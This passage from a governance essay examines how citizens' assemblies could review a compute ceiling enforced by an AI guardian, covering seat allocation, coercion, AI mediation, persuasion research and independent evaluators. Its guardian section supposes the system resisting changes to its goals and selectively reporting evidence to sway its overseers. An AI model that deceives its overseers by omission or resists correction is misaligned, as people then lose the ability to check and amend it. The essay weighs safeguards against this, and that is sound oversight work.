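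States could authorise a global assembly by writing its right to propose amendments into the treaty. Choosing members by lottery would still matter, because governments would have little reason to grant even this right to a group that resembled only its organisers.

### Counting people or counting states

A lottery with equal odds for everyone gives most of the seats to a few large countries. In the 2021 Global Assembly, 36 of the 100 members came from China and India. Under a two-thirds rule, those 36 could have blocked any proposal by voting together, because the other 64 members would have fallen short of the 67 votes needed. Members from the same country often disagree, however. The United States, whose companies conduct many of the largest AI training runs, had five members.

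Giving every state one seat creates the opposite problem. A resident of Singapore would then be about 250 times as likely to be picked as a resident of India. States with a small minority of the world's population could hold a majority of the seats.

The 2026 assembly compromised by capping the number of members from large countries and giving a slight advantage to people in the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Curato and colleagues mention the argument that the people most affected by a decision should have the most say in it. This principle is harder to apply to the ceiling. A catastrophe that killed everyone would threaten all countries equally, while the benefits of a larger medical model might go mainly to people with certain diseases, wherever they live.

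The formula for allocating seats would matter less if the assembly could only propose amendments and governments had to ratify them. Seats could be allocated by population, with each state getting one vote on ratification. An amendment would then need support from both the assembly and enough states, much as changes under the Montreal Protocol need majorities of both developing and developed countries. American officials would be unlikely to let a body with five American members in 100 set the limits, but they might let it make proposals that they could vote against.

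### Members who cannot speak freely

An equal lottery will also pick many people who live under authoritarian governments. In 2021, hosts in such countries found it difficult to approach strangers about an online political event. In some of these countries, official approval for online activities like the assembly took at least a year, so organisers had to seek legal advice on how to pay the hosts. Many members depended on a host for their internet connection, translator and pay, so a government could easily put pressure on members through their hosts.

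Suppose a government could dictate 18 votes, the number that China and India each had. If 40% of the other 82 members favoured a higher ceiling and the 18 all voted for it, the chance of a simple majority would rise from 1.7% to just over half. Under a two-thirds rule, it would stay well below 0.1%. However, the 18 could block proposals much more easily. If they all voted against a cut in the ceiling, it would need the support of 67 of the other 82 members to pass.

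Secret ballots would make it harder to punish members for their votes. In 2021, members had to explain each vote, and the organisers planned to publish a summary of these explanations. An assembly on the ceiling should also publish reasons, since outsiders need them to judge the proposal, but it should remove anything that could identify a member. Members would also need a place to join the discussion without an official in the room, and a translator their government had not chosen.

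Organisers could avoid these problems by excluding countries where people cannot speak freely. But an assembly without Chinese members would not reassure China, which would have one of the two original seats on the Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Chinese officials would have good reason to treat the assembly's proposals as those of a rival.

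## Who controls what the assembly is told?

Even members who can speak freely depend on other people for most of what they know about the ceiling. In an ordinary assembly, those people are the organisers and the witnesses they invite. An assembly reviewing a guardian's mandate might also have to rely on that same guardian for much of the evidence about the danger.

### Evidence from the system under review

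A guardian that policed training runs would have the best records of who had tried to break the limit, how, and what their models could do. It might also understand larger models better than any human expert. Members would want this information, but they would be judging the limit on evidence from the system that enforces it. A guardian that resisted changes to its own goals, as Goertzel's Nanny would, might choose evidence that favours the existing limit. It could do so without saying anything false, by reporting every near miss and leaving out the illegal training runs that proved harmless.

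The ceiling would also make this evidence hard to check. A medicines regulator can ask another laboratory to repeat a trial. But if the guardian effectively enforces a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, no university or company can learn what a model trained with 10²⁵ would do.

The value of a warning depends on how often the guardian would give one when there was no danger. Suppose members think a ceiling of 10²⁵ is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the guardian would warn of a real danger 95% of the time. If it would also warn 5% of the time when the ceiling was safe, a warning should raise the members' estimate of danger from 50% to 95%. If it would warn half the time when the ceiling was safe, their estimate should rise to only about 66%. Nobody could measure the rate of false warnings while the ceiling stood, because proving a warning false would require training models that the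 ceiling forbids.

An overcautious guardian's reassurance would be more informative than its warnings. In the example where the guardian gives false warnings half the time, a verdict that the higher ceiling was safe should lower the estimated chance of danger from 50% to about 9%. But members would have to know which way the guardian tended to err. A faulty guardian that stood to gain from larger models might reassure them too readily.

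### How organisers steer ordinary assemblies

Organisers can influence an assembly through the question, the choice of witnesses, the briefing text and the summary of members' views. British Columbia's government fixed the number of seats in its legislature, which put one voting system at a disadvantage before members had discussed any. Curato and colleagues thought the framing of the 2021 Global Assembly might have drawn members towards preventing climate change and away from adapting to it, an emphasis that may have suited richer people. They also found that members could not question the evidence thoroughly, because witnesses were not always there to answer. These are single cases, so it is hard to say how many votes a slanted question or an absent witness usually changes.

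Whoever decides when an assembly meets has influence too. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) describes five levels of power that an authority, such as an AI company, can give to a democratic process. At level 1, the authority chooses when to consult people and what to ask them, and interprets the answer itself. At level 2, it must carry out the decision unless it uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto it, and at level 3 it has no veto. At level 4, it commits to starting a process automatically whenever some condition is met. At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

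An automatic trigger for convening the assembly would suit the ceiling. A treaty might require an assembly whenever algorithms became three times as efficient, but if the guardian measured their efficiency, it would in practice decide when the assembly met. A fixed date every two years would be harder to manipulate. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against giving a process more power while it leaves members uninformed or cannot withstand hostile interference, since a bad decision could then bind the authority.

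The usual safeguards are an advisory board that includes opposing sides, members' right to call their own witnesses, and published transcripts. An assembly could adapt these safeguards to a guardian.

| Point of influence | What a guardian could do | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask only whether to keep the ceiling or lower it | A permanent citizens' council writes the question |
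| Witnesses | Suggest experts who depend on its data | Members call witnesses who have other sources |
| Briefing | Describe narrow escapes and omit harmless runs | Opposing sides each write a chapter, with access to the full records |
| Summary | Fold an objection into a vaguer statement | Members correct the draft, and organisers publish anonymised transcripts |

These safeguards work only if somebody on the other side knows enough to object. In South Korea, the reactors' supporters included nuclear engineers, who could challenge the opponents' chapter. But an advisory board on the ceiling could be balanced between optimists and pessimists even if they all got their figures from the guardian. A shared briefing that misleads everyone limits how reliable even a very large assembly can be, so members need a second source of facts more than another opinion about the same facts.

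### The Habermas Machine

An AI system could also influence an assembly by helping to run it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for divided groups to endorse (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

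About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. Another, called the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the top-ranked drafts go to the group. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce a revised set of drafts, and the members vote again. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

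A small error in the predictions can change the result. Suppose five members consider three drafts, which would keep the ceiling, raise it for medical models only, or raise it for everyone. Two members rank the drafts in that order and two in the reverse order. The fifth likes the medical exemption best and would rather keep the ceiling than raise it for everyone. The exemption beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two. But if the reward model wrongly predicts that the fifth member would put keeping the ceiling first, that draft beats both others by three votes to two. Members can still vote on the drafts they see, but they cannot choose one the system has left out.

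In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a participant who had trained as a mediator and could earn a bonus. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals and wrote shorter statements, but people still agreed more with the machine's after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous about which side to support rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions moved no closer to agreement.

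The experiments involved 5,734 people, all in Britain. They included a citizens' assembly of 200 people, matched to the British population, who met online for three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused such shifts. But their assembly heard no experts, and the machine cannot check facts. If every member shared a false belief about large training runs, the machine could turn that belief into a well-written statement that they would all endorse.

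Critics object to the goal of agreement. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers built the machine to bring people together and then treated agreement as evidence of success. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that participants write alone and never talk to one another. An AI model drafted the questions from a few examples, and the designers then removed any that might provoke offensive answers.

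Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is reasonable, but the machine searches for statements that win approval, and a fair description of a disagreement may not win it. If 20 of 100 members think a higher ceiling could kill everyone, the ratifiers need to know why. The assembly could ask such a system to draft a separate statement for each side.

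Participants may also trust the machine for the wrong reasons. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that people saw the machine as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method. Assembly members might trust a guardian because they have the same impression of it.

### What AI summaries leave out

In small groups, the machine gave minority views at least their proportional weight. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, which received a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after members' criticism. Minorities may fare worse in larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had AI models summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions at a time, on questions about tariffs and about how AI changes life. Every model represented people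 less well if they considered their own view a minority one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order of the contributions also affects the summary. Organisers could test for this by shuffling the contributions and running the summary again. If, for example, a concern about inspectors appeared in only half of the versions, a person should check the original comments.

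Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, notes that AI summarising tools often make participants sound more united than they were, and that neither participants nor organisers can easily tell. He would bar a tool from public use unless independent tests showed that it preserved rare and dissenting views about as well as human summarisers do. No international standard for such tools exists yet.

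Checking is easier when the system works in stages. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, suggests finding common ground at tables of ten people, then among clusters of ten tables. An assembly of 100 would need only ten tables and one final stage. Members could compare their table's statement with the final text to see where an objection had disappeared.

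An AI summary can also distort people's values. According to Landemore, The Economist compared 25 leading AI models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. They also tended to narrow the range of the world's moral views. Using a Chinese model might not help much, since *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that American values persist in such models. If a member said that her village should decide together whether to accept a risk, a summary might turn this into a point about individual consent.

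AI translation could reduce the dominance of English that members of the 2021 Global Assembly complained about, but it works worst for languages with little written material to train on. Speakers of those languages would still need human translators.

### How far a model can move opinion

Members would learn a lot from questioning the guardian directly, but AI is more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about politics. A conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after one experiment, about two-fifths of the effect remained.

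The models were most persuasive when they were instructed to supply facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An assembly might therefore need to check the guardian's claims most carefully when it finds them especially convincing.

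*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how much AI and human experts changed people's opinions. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than that. Among people who initially opposed the view they heard, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

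Suppose 40 members of a 100-member assembly support a higher ceiling and 60 oppose it. If 48% of the opponents changed sides and no supporters did, 69 members would support it, enough for a two-thirds majority but not for DemocracyNext's threshold of 75–80%. At the rates for human persuaders, only 54 to 60 members would support it. These figures probably overstate how many members of a real assembly would change sides, because they would have several days to decide, hear opposing witnesses and talk with one another. The people in the experiment talked alone with one persuader, typically for about 14 minutes.

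A guardian might also be far more capable than today's models. The 2025 experiments suggest that training a model with ten times as much computation makes it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, so a guardian would not necessarily be irresistible. But nobody has tested a system much more intelligent than the people it talks to.

AI had an advantage because it could supply a lot of information quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An assembly could impose the same limits on the guardian, but members would then learn less from it. A better rule might be to put questions to the guardian in writing and have experts check its answers before members read them.

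A ban on deliberate persuasion would not be enough. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with a model that had no instructions to persuade still shifted opinions by about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a control group. The choice of model also matters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the most persuasive model shifted opinions on the minimum wage about 1.6 times as much as the least persuasive. The effects extend beyond survey answers, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects in an experiment with real petitions.

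### Evidence too dangerous to share

Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. If someone found a way to train a powerful model with a tenth of the usual computation, members would need to know, because a ceiling of 10²⁴ would allow much more powerful models than it appeared to. But publishing the method would let anyone use it. Nick Bostrom calls the risk of harm from spreading true information an information hazard.

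Evidence shown to a whole assembly would be hard to keep secret. If each of 100 members had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%, compared with about 5% for five people. Most members would therefore have to rely on a few intermediaries with security clearance to read the evidence and explain what it implied. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases, where a cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it, but generally cannot discuss it with them afterwards.

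If one government chose the intermediaries, members from rival countries would have little reason to trust them. Each main group of states could instead nominate one, and the assembly could choose others by lot from its own members. Members should ask questions that the intermediaries can answer without revealing the secret, such as whether the evidence pushes the risk above the level the assembly has set as acceptable. Each intermediary should answer before hearing the others. If four say yes and one says no, members learn that there is some doubt, which a joint answer might have hidden.

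Institutions can use secrecy to hide embarrassing evidence along with dangerous evidence. Someone other than the guardian should therefore decide what to withhold and publish a list of withheld items with a reason for each. Even then, the public would have to accept an amendment without seeing the grounds for it, which is close to what Lafont calls blind deference. Secret evidence might justify temporarily lowering the ceiling, but a proposal to raise it should rest on evidence that outsiders can examine, because they may find a flaw that everyone with clearance has missed.

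### Outside evaluators as witnesses

Members would depend less on the guardian if independent evaluators could inspect it from the inside. Landemore and Tang note that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but the companies engage these evaluators themselves.

Evaluators with similar access to a guardian could compare its briefing with its records and tell the assembly what the guardian had left out. Rival states would also have more reason to believe an assembly that had heard from them.

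Some of what the evaluators found might be too dangerous to publish, so somebody would need the right to redact their reports. Even a narrow redaction could remove the one figure the vote depended on, such as the guardian's rate of false warnings. The cleared intermediaries could decide what to redact, but the guardian and the organisation that built it should not. The evaluators should be free to tell members whether a redaction had removed anything that might change their vote. A treaty would also have to guarantee the evaluators' access, since a guardian or its builder might otherwise withdraw it after an unfavourable report.

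Evaluators might not understand a system more intelligent than they are. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes research in which AI models' criticisms helped people find more flaws in written summaries. Evaluators could use other models to search the guardian's briefing for contradictions and missing records. The ceiling would keep those models below 10²⁴ FLOP, so they might be much weaker than the guardian. They might still find its mistakes, because finding mistakes in work is often easier than producing it.

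The evaluators could brief an assembly more independently on some subjects than on others. They could measure the power that data centres use, inspect chips and study models below the ceiling without the guardian's help. For models above the ceiling, they would mostly be checking the guardian's reasoning. To test that reasoning, they could train new models below the ceiling after the guardian has made sealed predictions of what each will be able to do. Accurate predictions at 10²³ and just under 10²⁴ would give members some reason to trust a forecast for 10²⁵, though less if new abilities tend to appear suddenly. The same tests would show how often the guardian warned of dangers that did not appear.
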